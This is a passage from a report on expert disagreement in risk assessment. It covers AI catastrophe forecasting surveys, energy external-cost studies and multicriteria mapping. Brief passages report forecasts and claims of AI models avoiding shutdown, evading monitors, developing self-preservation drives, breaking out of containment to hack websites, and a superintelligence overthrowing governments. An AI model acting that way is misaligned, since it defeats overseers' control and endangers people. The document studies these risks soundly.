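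Catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the world's population fell below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, and stayed there for at least a million years. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited outside events, namely the attention that AI risk had received from policymakers and the public since the release of GPT-4.

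Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not seem to explain the deadlock. The institute also tested whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things in the near future. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that events would mostly settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They then estimated how likely each answer was and what they would believe after learning it.

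An invented case shows how resolving a crux can narrow a disagreement. Ann puts the risk at 20% and Bob puts it at 1%. The crux is whether an AI model will pass some test by 2030. Ann gives a pass a 50% chance, and would move to 24% after a pass and 16% after a failure. Bob gives a pass a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% after a pass and 0.5% after a failure. Their gap of 19 points would shrink to 18.5 after a pass and 15.5 after a failure. It shrinks either way because they disagree about how likely a pass is. If they both gave a pass the same probability, the gap would on average stay the same.

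The best real crux did less than that. It was whether ARC Evals (now METR) would find before 2030 that AI models could act autonomously in certain ways, including avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. Other questions might do better, and people may be poor judges of how they will react to news. Still, after weeks of looking for near-term evidence that would bring them together, the participants expected that evidence to leave almost all of their disagreement in place.

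The groups differed more on four long-run questions: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities in every field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will remain to kill every human, and how well society will respond. These disagreements stemmed from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

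The gap narrowed when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction, such as a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Many sceptics also considered their own estimates for this century worryingly high. One thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. A reader who saw only the 20% and the 0.12% would probably assume that the two groups wanted very different policies, which would be wrong for some participants.

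These numbers are more than three years old. They are also weak evidence of how opinion is spread among experts in general, because the institute chose people who disagreed.

LEAP, which began with 339 experts, is better suited to that question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A map that showed only each assessor's best guess would leave out the second half. Agreement can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that the two groups forecast similar levels of progress on most questions, but that forecasters often gave very different reasons for similar numbers. METR and Anthropic likewise gave different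 reasons when both called the risk low.

### Facts and values in the Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts in 37 countries for a three-round survey in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI misalignment. Each expert rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

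For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carried on as they were, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Under current practice, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts, the estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 18% to 11% for the concentration of power. No risk fell below 5%. The 24 estimates cannot simply be added, because one event could count under several headings. Experts may also have imagined quite different policies when they read "pragmatic".

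Experts still disagreed about catastrophes after three rounds. Most expected substantial harm, but they differed sharply over how likely the worst level of harm was, especially for risks such as misalignment, which have no historical record to start from.

The study also covered who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is most responsible for dealing with it. Experts largely agreed at the extremes, rating users and the public as highly vulnerable, and governments and the developers of general-purpose AI as highly responsible. They disagreed more about the middle of each scale. Saeri and colleagues consider the disagreement about vulnerability largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed to what, and the disagreement about responsibility largely normative. More data will not settle, for example, whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for harm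 done by its customers' AI systems, because that depends on how much blame belongs to distant causes.

This distinction is useful, but it rests on their reading of the two questions, not on a test of what would change people's minds. Their definition of responsibility also blurs it, because it combined an actor's obligation to act with its ability to act and its causal influence on the harm, and the last two are at least partly matters of fact. Two experts could rate a cloud provider differently because they disagree about whether it has a duty to intervene, or about whether it has the means to. An assessor mapping the disagreement would have to ask about obligation, ability and influence separately.

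### Tool or agent?

Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

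Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 on "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. Safety researchers also leaned towards agreeing that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), with an average of 3.57, while the other two groups leaned towards disagreeing. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

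Field thinks unfamiliarity with AI safety explains part of the divide. The least worried respondents knew least about it, and 63% of the whole sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. But the causation could run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The 2023 collaboration also counts against the explanation, because its sceptics learned to state the opposing case well and still hardly changed their views. The safety researchers in Field's sample knew less than others about some standard machine learning concepts.

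### Who counts as an expert?

Field's averages depend on who took part. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.13, where 3 is neutral). Safety researchers disagreed on average (1.57), but they made up only about 9% of the sample. If safety researchers, academics and industry staff had each made up a third, the average would have been 2.80, leaning slightly towards disagreement. No mixture is obviously correct. Safety researchers have thought most about the question, but many entered the field because they were already worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship programme, with which Field was affiliated.

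Selection also affects the other studies. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The Delphi researchers accepted volunteers, and only 20% of the people whose invitations could be traced completed the survey. They acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. Some sceptics also decline to take part. AI Impacts, a research group, invited about 20,000 researchers to its third survey, and half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, read the questions and declined because he thought they took the existential threat for granted.

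Surveys that ask open questions give a different impression. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes one in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Existential threat was not the main answer. This is compatible with the higher figures elsewhere, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

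One could instead rely on superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, but mostly on shorter-term and more ordinary questions. Their record on AI is mixed. In 2022 they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the tournament's experts gave 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that standard in 2025, so both groups' forecasts were too low, and the superforecasters' more so, although one result about mathematics is weak evidence about who is right on extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that on the arrival of AGI there are only different groups of experts with different weaknesses. A risk assessment that reports a spread of opinion should therefore explain how the assessors were chosen, because a company can widen or narrow the spread by choosing whom to ask.

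### Four sources of disagreement

The disagreements in these studies fall into roughly four kinds, which call for different treatment in an assessment.

- **Evidence that could arrive soon.** Examples are whether AI can take over AI research, and whether a model can evade its monitors. Assessors can name the result that would change their conclusion, and then look for it.
- **Long-run models of the world.** Examples are whether highly capable AI systems will tend to have dangerous goals, and whether societies will adapt in time. Near-term results bear on these only loosely.
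- **Values.** People who agree on every probability may still differ over how much risk is tolerable, how far benefits can offset it, and who ought to be responsible.
- **Definitions.** Two experts may seem to disagree because one means a $100 billion loss by "catastrophe" and the other means extinction.

Disagreements over definitions are the easiest to resolve, though even specialists make mistakes with them. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) drew criticism because the institute had reported that experts gave a "rapid progress" scenario a 23% probability. It had actually asked them to estimate what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario fitted best, and it corrected the wording.

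The surveys suggest that the pace of AI progress accounts for less of the disagreement than the long-run models do. In the 2026 panel, the median expert's estimate of catastrophe by 2100 was 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. The superforecasters of 2022 more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. These increases, by a factor of about four or five, are large but far smaller than the factor of 160 between the 2023 groups. The comparison is loose because the studies asked different people about different outcomes.

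These disagreements matter less for a typical release decision, because a company can decide about one model without knowing the chance of extinction by 2100. It does need to know what the model can do, which is mostly a question about evidence.

### What progress in 2026 has changed

AI progress has brought some forecasters closer together on how capable AI will become. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares panel members' forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, made in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. On the scale used, 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. If AGI comes this century, the superforecasters now expect it in 2047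 and the experts in 2050.

AI has progressed faster than even these forecasters expected. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. By autumn 2026 an AI system had solved one in 88 hours.

That result helped change the mind of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI has become extremely good at well-defined problems whose answers it can check, and that much AI research consists of such problems. He also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's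 research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium problem without being able to do so, and that AI companies care more about methods that work than about new theory.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced. In a debate published on November 27, he gave a 10–20% chance that, over the next three years, better AI would make better use of the same computing power and data to produce still better AI, until a decade of progress took perhaps six months. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, rounds this to about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 producing AI better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project,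 who thinks companies will probably automate AI research fully by 2027 or soon after, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, he and a colleague had argued that AGI would take another three decades. The two milestones may not be quite the same, but his forecast is clearly much earlier now.

The gap need not shrink if worried experts become more worried at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* tracks named individuals, since an average can change because different people answered. It shows Kokotajlo moving his forecast later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a 1 in 3 chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to Patel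 (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

People may not change their minds when evidence they once said would be decisive arrives. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago sceptical colleagues would have named two signs that it was time to panic: AI agents breaking out of containment to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems. Both have now happened, and he complains that some sceptics just name a new sign. He is relying on memory, and a person can reasonably decide that an old test was a bad one. Still, his account gives assessors a good reason to write down in advance which results would change their conclusions,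 and how.

Progress in mathematics does little to settle the long-run questions. Erdil and Kokotajlo also differed over how AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and over how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice. A worried expert can argue that weak models have little to gain from behaving badly, while a more hopeful one can argue that models have so far kept behaving well despite large gains in ability. Progress has not settled the choice of policy either. Both men think that even Erdil's probability is high enough to justify a serious plan, but Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, while Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially.

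## What happened when energy risks were reduced to a single figure?

Energy economists have been trying to sum up the harm from power stations in a single figure since the early 1980s, long before anyone assessed the risks of frontier AI. When a plant burns coal, some people downwind fall ill, and the price of electricity does not include that harm. Economists call such harm to health or the environment an external cost. If they can express it in cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), a government can add it to the cost of generation, compare coal with nuclear or wind power on equal terms, and tax each accordingly.

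By 1994, regulators in 29 US states required utilities to take some account of environmental costs when choosing a source of electricity, according to *Studies of the Environmental Costs of Electricity* (1994), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress.

### Three ways to price the damage

*Valuing the Environmental Impacts of Electricity Generation* (Sundqvist and Soderholm, 2002) surveyed 63 studies from the 1980s and 1990s, which used three main methods.

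The abatement cost method uses the cost of preventing pollution as a stand-in for the harm it does. If the law makes plants spend $1,500 to remove a ton of sulphur dioxide, the analyst assumes that lawmakers thought a ton did about $1,500 of harm. This is quick but circular, because it assumes the existing rules are right, and regulators want the figure partly to find out whether they are. The method can also get the cost of prevention wrong. One American study used the price of scrubbers, which clean a plant's exhaust, and estimated $1,500–2,000 a ton. Although a ton was no less harmful than before, permits to emit one then traded for $100–200 for most of the 1990s, partly because many plants found it cheaper to switch to low-sulphur coal.

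A top-down damage study estimates all the harm a pollutant does in a country, works out the share due to power stations, and divides that share by the electricity they generate. The result is a national average, which reveals little about a particular plant.

In a bottom-up damage study, the analyst traces the pollution from one plant, estimating how much the plant emits, where the wind carries it, how many people breathe it in, how much illness and death results, and what that harm costs in money. The best-known example is ExternE, which the European Commission launched with the US Department of Energy in the early 1990s. Bottom-up studies had become the norm by the late 1990s. Their weakness is that analysts tend to leave out harms for which they have no data.

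Even the last step, putting a monetary value on deaths, can produce very different results. Suppose a plant generates 5 billion kWh a year and its pollution kills 100 people, each of them ten years early. The external cost is 6 cents per kWh if the analyst values each death at $3 million, but 2 cents if she values each lost year of life at $100,000. Both conventions are respectable, and ExternE moved from the first to the second for deaths from air pollution between its 1995 and 1999 reports.

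### What the 63 studies found

The table gives Sundqvist and Soderholm's results in 1998 US cents per kWh. For comparison, the cheapest new power plants of the time generated electricity for about 2.5–7 cents.

| Source | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 0.03 | 9.11 | 39.93 |
| Coal | 0.004 | 6.38 | 67.72 |
| Biomass | 0 | 2.68 | 22.09 |
| Gas | 0.003 | 2.62 | 13.22 |
| Nuclear | 0.0003 | 0.81 | 64.45 |
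| Solar | 0 | 0.76 | 2.20 |
| Wind | 0 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Hydro | 0 | 0.32 | 26.26 |

The highest estimate for coal is about 17,000 times the lowest, and for nuclear power the factor is about 215,000. (The survey misprints these factors as percentages.) These factors overstate the disagreement because the lowest estimates are close to zero. Whether nuclear power does 0.0003 or 0.01 cents of harm makes no difference to any policy. It matters much more whether the external cost of coal is almost nothing or about ten times the cost of generating the electricity.

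In a 1993 study, the California Energy Commission priced the same pollutants in the same districts by two methods, damage cost and abatement cost. In the San Joaquin Valley, a pound of sulphur oxides came to $0.99 by damage cost and $11.71 by abatement cost. Abatement cost gave the higher figure in most cases, but in the South Coast district a pound of fine particles came to $31.32 by damage cost and $3.75 by abatement cost. An analyst therefore can't correct for the choice of method by multiplying everything by a fixed factor.

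Olav Hohmeyer's 1988 study of German power shows the effect of scope, meaning which harms an analyst counts. Its lower estimates were 7.17 cents for nuclear power and 2.37 cents for fossil fuels. But Sundqvist and Soderholm found that over 80% of the nuclear figure came from a charge for using up uranium and from public spending on research. Without those two items it would be under 1.5 cents, though a fair comparison would also remove any similar items from the fossil figure. Sundqvist and Soderholm doubt that using up a resource is an external cost, since the real prices of most such resources have fallen over time. This is partly a dispute about what counts as harm, which Stirling would call ambiguity.

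### Could the figures support any ranking?

In *Limits to the value of external costs* (1997), Stirling identified more than 20 dimensions along which the environmental effects of energy options differ. He also surveyed over a decade of results and found that they ranked the options in different orders. He later concluded from 63 studies that their ranges overlapped so much that one could use them to defend almost any ranking. Sundqvist and Soderholm agree that the overlap makes ranking difficult, but they think a tentative order is still possible, in which coal and oil tend to have the highest external costs and wind, solar and hydropower the lowest.

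Stirling is right about the pooled ranges. Someone could take the lowest figure for coal and the highest for wind and conclude that wind does 220 times as much harm, but those figures come from studies that counted different things. Comparing coal and wind within the same study is fairer, because the same analysts applied roughly the same rules to both.

Sundqvist and Soderholm's study-by-study list allows ten such comparisons of coal with wind, from eight studies. In nine of them, the whole range for wind lies below the whole range for coal. In the tenth, from 1982, the ranges overlap. The studies could all omit the same thing, such as the cost of keeping other plants ready for when the wind drops. Even so, "almost any order" is too strong a claim for coal and wind.

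That claim is much closer to the truth for nuclear power. Hohmeyer's 1988 range for nuclear lies entirely above the range for fossil fuels. Pearce and colleagues' 1992 figure for nuclear in Britain, 0.81 cents, is well below their range for coal, 2.67–14.43. Van Horen's 1996 ranges for South Africa, 1.34–4.54 for nuclear and 0.90–5.01 for coal, overlap, so either source could have the higher figure.

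Hydropower's low cost is less certain than its median suggests. In ExternE's 1999 results, its estimated cost was 0.32 cents in Norway but 7.83–18.54 cents in Sweden, where the estimate for coal was 0.84–16.93 cents. The Swedish hydropower study priced ecological and social effects, while some studies elsewhere left out even the loss of river recreation.

The ranking can also depend on the kind of average. Nuclear power has a lower median estimate of harm than gas (0.81 against 2.62) but a higher mean (7.12 against 4.61), because a few very high estimates pull the nuclear mean up. Someone who thinks those estimates are mistakes will prefer the median, while someone who thinks they reflect a real possibility of a severe accident has a reason to prefer the mean.

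So the literature supports a firm conclusion about coal and wind, and a conditional one about nuclear power and hydropower. Either a single ranking or a general statement that the experts disagree would hide that difference.

### Sites, methods and values

A wide spread in the results is reasonable if the studies measured different things. A plant's pollution harms more people beside a city than in a desert, so a good method should give different answers for the two locations.

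*The True Cost of Electric Power* (Burtraw, Krupnick and Sampson, 2012), a review for the research institute Resources for the Future, describes an American bottom-up study that estimated the health cost of air pollution from coal plants of the same design at two sites. The cost was 0.091 cents per kWh at the site with 870,000 people living within 50 miles, and about 0.001 cents at the site with 98,000. The review also describes a 2010 study by the US National Research Council, which applied one method to 406 existing coal plants. With the lowest and highest 5% excluded, its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 12.6 cents per kWh, a factor of 63, so any single figure for "coal" would be wrong for many of those plants. Coal was about 20 times worse than gas on average, but the cleanest coal plants did less damage per kWh than the dirtiest gas plants.

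Krupnick and Burtraw had gone further in 1996 by comparing three major bottom-up studies, including the first version of ExternE. They found the estimates consistent once they adjusted for essential differences between the sites, mainly in how the air carried the pollution and how many people it reached. This is the best evidence against reading too much into the spread of estimates. But all three studies used the bottom-up method, and two came from the same transatlantic collaboration, in which Krupnick and Burtraw's own institute took part. The studies' agreement shows that similar methods give similar answers after adjustment, but not whether a different method would also give those answers.

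*Electricity externality studies*, a Swedish thesis, tested the wider literature statistically. It found that the choice of method affected the estimates, and it found no statistical support for the common view that plant location explains most of the differences. This is compatible with Krupnick and Burtraw, because location can account for most of the gap between three similar studies even if method and scope account for much of the gap between dozens of dissimilar ones. The thesis also found that renewables did less harm than fossil fuels on average, which supports the tentative ranking.

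Some apparent differences of method turn out to be differences in one input. Schleisner (1998), in *Review of Externality Valuation*, compared a top-down Swiss study of gas with a bottom-up ExternE study. The Swiss figure was 9.1–13.6 cents and ExternE's central figure was 1.9. The Swiss study valued the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $160–230, several times ExternE's central value. When Schleisner used ExternE's highest value for carbon, about $180, ExternE's figure for gas rose to 10.15 cents, within the Swiss range.

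The value of a ton of carbon depends partly on climate science, but also on how much weight to give people who are not yet born. ExternE's middle estimate for climate damage was 1.73 cents per kWh if harm counts for 3% less with each year's delay, and 4.32 cents if it counts for 1% less. Hohmeyer had avoided most of this question by counting only the cost of raising about 1,000 km of German sea defences. A government has to choose among such assumptions, but it can't do that from a study that reports only a total based on one set of them.

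### Did later work narrow the spread?

*The hidden costs of energy and mobility* (Sovacool, Kim and Yang, 2021) collected 288 cost estimates from 83 electricity studies published between 1990 and 2019. In 2018 US cents, the estimates range from 0.019 to 157.9 for coal and from 0.002 to 54 for nuclear. The highest estimate is about 8,300 times the lowest for coal and 27,000 times for nuclear. These ratios are smaller than in the earlier survey but still very large. The spread for wind grew, with the highest estimate rising from 0.88 cents in the earlier survey to 42 cents.

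This is a poor test of whether the field has converged, since the later survey also includes many old studies, and adding studies can't narrow the range from lowest to highest. The medians are more informative, and their general order has held up better than any of the numbers. Coal (8.10) and oil (6.64) are still far above gas (2.95), which is still far above nuclear (0.38), wind (0.20) and hydropower (0.13). Biomass has fallen to 0.77, so the earlier survey's warning that it does much more harm than other renewables looks weaker.

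Sovacool and colleagues also produced a new single figure, $11.6 trillion a year for the world's external costs from electricity. They multiplied their mean external cost per kWh by 162,820 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kWh). The median would have given $3.8 trillion. A bigger problem is that 162,820 TWh is roughly the world's supply of all energy, including the fuel in cars and boilers. Readers can find this mistake from the article's own figure for coal-fired generation, 10,123 TWh or 38% of the total, which implies only about 26,600 TWh of electricity. On that basis, the mean gives about $1.9 trillion, a sixth of the published figure.

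### What a study's own range leaves out

Stirling complained that many individual reports left little room for doubt, giving narrow uncertainty ranges or none. This is only partly fair, because the Office of Technology Assessment examined eight studies and found that all of them acknowledged substantial uncertainty. When they gave ranges, these were often at least as large as the estimates.

More seriously, even a wide range can miss what another competent team would find. ExternE's 1995 estimate for British coal, 0.98 cents, was well below its 1999 range of 4.06–33.01 cents. Much of the increase came from adding climate damage and deaths from long-term exposure to polluted air. For German coal, ExternE's 1999 range was 2.38–23.67 cents, and two other bottom-up studies produced estimates entirely below that range. Friedrich and colleagues estimated 0.36–0.86 cents in the early 1990s, and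 Maddison estimated 0.71 cents in 1999.

None of these analysts necessarily made a mistake. A study's range usually reflects uncertainty about the inputs to its own model, such as how many people fall ill at a given level of pollution, but rarely about whether the analysts should have used a different model or counted different harms. Nobody can observe the true external cost, so the estimates can't be checked against it.

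Three years before Stirling's paper, the Office of Technology Assessment called isolated estimates "nearly meaningless" without the assumptions behind them and advised against presenting them as a study's final result. People still present them that way. The World Nuclear Association's *Externalities of Electricity Generation* uses European figures to argue that nuclear power has about a tenth of the external costs of coal. The European Environment Agency's *External costs of electricity production, 1990 and 2005* warns readers to treat its nuclear figures with caution because they include only some of the external costs. The association's figure may well be right, but readers need that warning to know what it covers.

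### The same test for AI

Nobody could run this test on energy studies until there were dozens of them. For AI, it would require several teams to independently estimate the same risk, such as how much releasing a particular model raises the chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people within two years. Each team would see the same evidence, list the pathways it had counted, and commit to a range before seeing the other teams' answers.

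Suppose three teams put the increase at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200, and each believes it is right to within a factor of three. Their ranges don't overlap, so a company that published any one of them as the uncertainty about its model would mislead readers. The teams could then repeat the exercise with an agreed scope and shared inputs, much as Krupnick and Burtraw did. If their estimates converged, the original gap was mostly about what to count; otherwise, the teams disagree about how attackers or models behave. Each team should also rank the options for release. They might all find that selling access only to vetted customers is much safer than publishing the model's weights, even if they disagree a hundredfold about how dangerous either would be.

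Existing AI assessments don't yet provide this test. Mowshowitz reported a 400-fold range for a new biological weapon, but it comes entirely from Anthropic's inputs. The energy studies suggest that another team's range could lie partly or wholly outside it. METR judged the misalignment risk after reading Anthropic's argument, so its answer was not independent. The LEAP panel comes closer because many experts answer the same questions, but those questions are about AI in general, and a company needs an answer about one model.

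The teams would also need to use different methods. One might build up its estimate from tests of the model, as ExternE did from measurements of a plant, and another from the record of past attempts to make biological weapons. If every team started with the developer's own tests, they might agree closely and all miss the same danger.

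## How does multicriteria mapping work, and what did it find about GM crops?

In 1997, the year he criticised single figures for the harm from power stations, Stirling began developing a method that would show how an assessor's choices affect the result, for a joint project between companies, officials, academics and campaigners, according to the STEPS Centre's *Multicriteria Mapping*. (He co-directed the centre.)

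Multicriteria mapping (MCM) uses the same arithmetic as multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA), in which an analyst scores each option on several criteria, weights the criteria and adds up the weighted scores. People usually use MCDA to find the best option, as a British committee on nuclear waste later did. In MCM, each participant does the calculation separately, and the analyst publishes the results side by side.

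### The interview

*Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) describes a typical interview with a specialist, which takes two to three hours. Beforehand, the researchers choose a question that people on every side accept as fair, such as how society should manage its food needs. They also choose a few "core options", usually no more than six, which everyone must score so that the results are comparable. Participants can then add their own options.

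Next, the participant lists the criteria that matter for choosing between the options. Coburn and colleagues advise researchers not to supply a list, because doing so might steer participants. They also suggest starting with three or four criteria and stopping at about twelve, because scoring more than that gets exhausting.

Participants can also set "principles", which rule an option out however well it does otherwise. Many economists consider such absolute rules irrational. Coburn and colleagues reply that a dictionary orders words in the same way, putting a word beginning with A before a word beginning with B, whatever letters follow.

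Scoring takes the longest, at 60 to 90 minutes. The participant gives each option two scores on each criterion, one under pessimistic assumptions and one under optimistic ones. Higher scores are always better. The interviewer writes down the assumptions behind each score, and Coburn and colleagues consider these notes at least as important as the numbers.

A score measures how much the participant values a result, so she can't just copy it from the data. If she thinks three options carry a 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and she cares about expected deaths, her scores should be more like 0, 91 and 100. This is because moving from the first option to the second removes ten times as much danger as moving from the second to the third. Scores of 20, 50 and 80 may look natural because each option is ten times safer than the last, but they would value both moves equally.

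The pessimistic score can also miss catastrophic risks. If participants ask how extreme their assumptions should be, interviewers tell them to cover what seems "reasonably likely". That works for crop yields, but a participant who gives a biological attack a 1 in 1,000 chance may leave it out of even her pessimistic case. Interviewers would do better to ask each participant for the probability itself, and base the optimistic and pessimistic scores on the lowest and highest estimates she finds reasonable.

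The participant then weights the criteria. A weight should reflect how much the difference between the worst and best options on that criterion matters, not how important the subject is in general. If all the options cost nearly the same, even someone who worries a lot about money should give cost little weight.

Finally, the software multiplies each of an option's scores by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. If the weights sum to 1, this total is a weighted average of the option's scores. (MCM users call these totals "ranks", although they are not first, second and third places.) The participant may then change the weights until the totals seem right, but should change the scores only for a concrete reason, such as a forgotten issue.

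This lets people work backwards from the answer they want. Interviewers who suspect this don't intervene, but they ask for reasons and record them. An MCM interview is therefore a poor test of whether someone's preference came from her stated reasons. It is better at showing what she would have to believe and care about for the preference to make sense.

### A developer and a critic

Suppose the imagined company from earlier has three options: release the model to everyone, release it in stages starting with customers whose identity the company has checked, or hold it back. One of its developers and an outside critic each score the options from 0 to 100 on two criteria, avoiding catastrophe and benefit to users. The developer weights the criteria equally, while the critic gives avoiding catastrophe a weight of 0.9 and benefit 0.1. The table gives each person's pessimistic and optimistic scores,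 with midpoints in brackets.

| | Avoiding catastrophe | Benefit | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: release | 70–95 (82.5) | 90–100 (95) | 80–97.5 (88.75) |
| Developer: staged release | 85–95 (90) | 50–70 (60) | 67.5–82.5 (75) |
| Developer: hold back | 95–100 (97.5) | 0–10 (5) | 47.5–55 (51.25) |
| Critic: release | 15–65 (40) | 70–90 (80) | 20.5–67.5 (44) |
| Critic: staged release | 45–85 (65) | 40–60 (50) | 44.5–82.5 (63.5) |
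| Critic: hold back | 80–95 (87.5) | 0–5 (2.5) | 72–86 (79) |

The developer's midpoint for release, for example, is 0.5 × 82.5 + 0.5 × 95 = 88.75. Based on the midpoints, the developer prefers release, then staged release, then holding back, and the critic has the opposite order.

The ranges show how firm each preference is. The critic scores holding back higher at its worst (72) than release at its best (67.5). The developer's preference for release is less firm, because staged release at its best (82.5) scores slightly higher than release at its worst (80). But that overlap only matters if release can go badly while staged release goes well. This can happen if the danger comes from anonymous users, because a staged release would keep them out at first. If the danger is theft of the model, both options would probably suffer together, and release would stay ahead. Only the interviewer's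 notes can show which danger the developer had in mind.

To find out what the two disagree about, an analyst can swap their weights and keep their scores the same. With the critic's weights, the developer's totals are 83.75 for release, 87 for staged release and 88.25 for holding back. With the developer's equal weights, the critic's totals are 60, 57.5 and 45. Each now has the other's original first choice, so this dispute is about weights, and another test of the company's filter might not change either person's mind.

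The two would still disagree if they adopted weights halfway between their own, at 0.7 and 0.3. The developer would put release first (86.25), and the critic would put holding back first (62, just ahead of staged release at 60.5). The remaining disagreement would be about how dangerous release would be, and better evidence could help resolve it. An analyst should therefore try a range of weights as well as swapping the two parties' weights.

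Principles can determine the choice without any weights. If the critic rules out any option that scores below 50 for avoiding catastrophe under pessimistic assumptions, only holding back remains. The same rule eliminates no options when applied to the developer's scores.

### Why not average the two?

Averaging the midpoint totals gives about 66 for release, 69 for staged release and 65 for holding back. Staged release has the highest average, although both people ranked it second. It might still be a sensible compromise, but it would be false to report that "our assessors found staged release to be the best option".

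The option with the best average can also change when scores are rescaled. The MCM software rescales each participant's scores on each criterion so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, a step the example leaves out. This stops a criterion from counting for more just because someone marked it on a longer scale. The developer's scores for avoiding catastrophe run from 70 to 100, so the 82.5 for release becomes (82.5 − 70) ÷ (100 − 70), or about 0.42. If the analyst rescales both people's scores and keeps their weights, each person still ranks the options in the same order, but holding back now has the highest average at 0.65, followed by staged release at 0.63 and release at 0.53.

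In a real interview, the participants would choose their weights with the stretched scale in mind, so they might choose different ones. Still, a technical step that doesn't affect either person's preferences can change which option ranks first on average.

The MCM software can average results across participants. Coburn and colleagues accept that decision-makers will want an overall result, but advise treating it with great caution. Besides the theoretical problem that Arrow identified, the analyst has to decide whether the participants are typical of the groups they come from, how many people each group should have, and whether to count everyone equally or give more weight to people who know more or have less to gain.

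MCM analysts instead look for patterns. They group participants whose views seem alike, then regroup them to see whether the pattern holds. This leaves much to the analyst's judgement, so Coburn and colleagues recommend that several people do the grouping separately, discuss any differences and keep a log. The results may still seem more rigorous than they are. The STEPS Centre warns that the software is so easy to use that people may collect numbers quickly and superficially, which can make the results misleading.

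### Twelve people on oilseed rape

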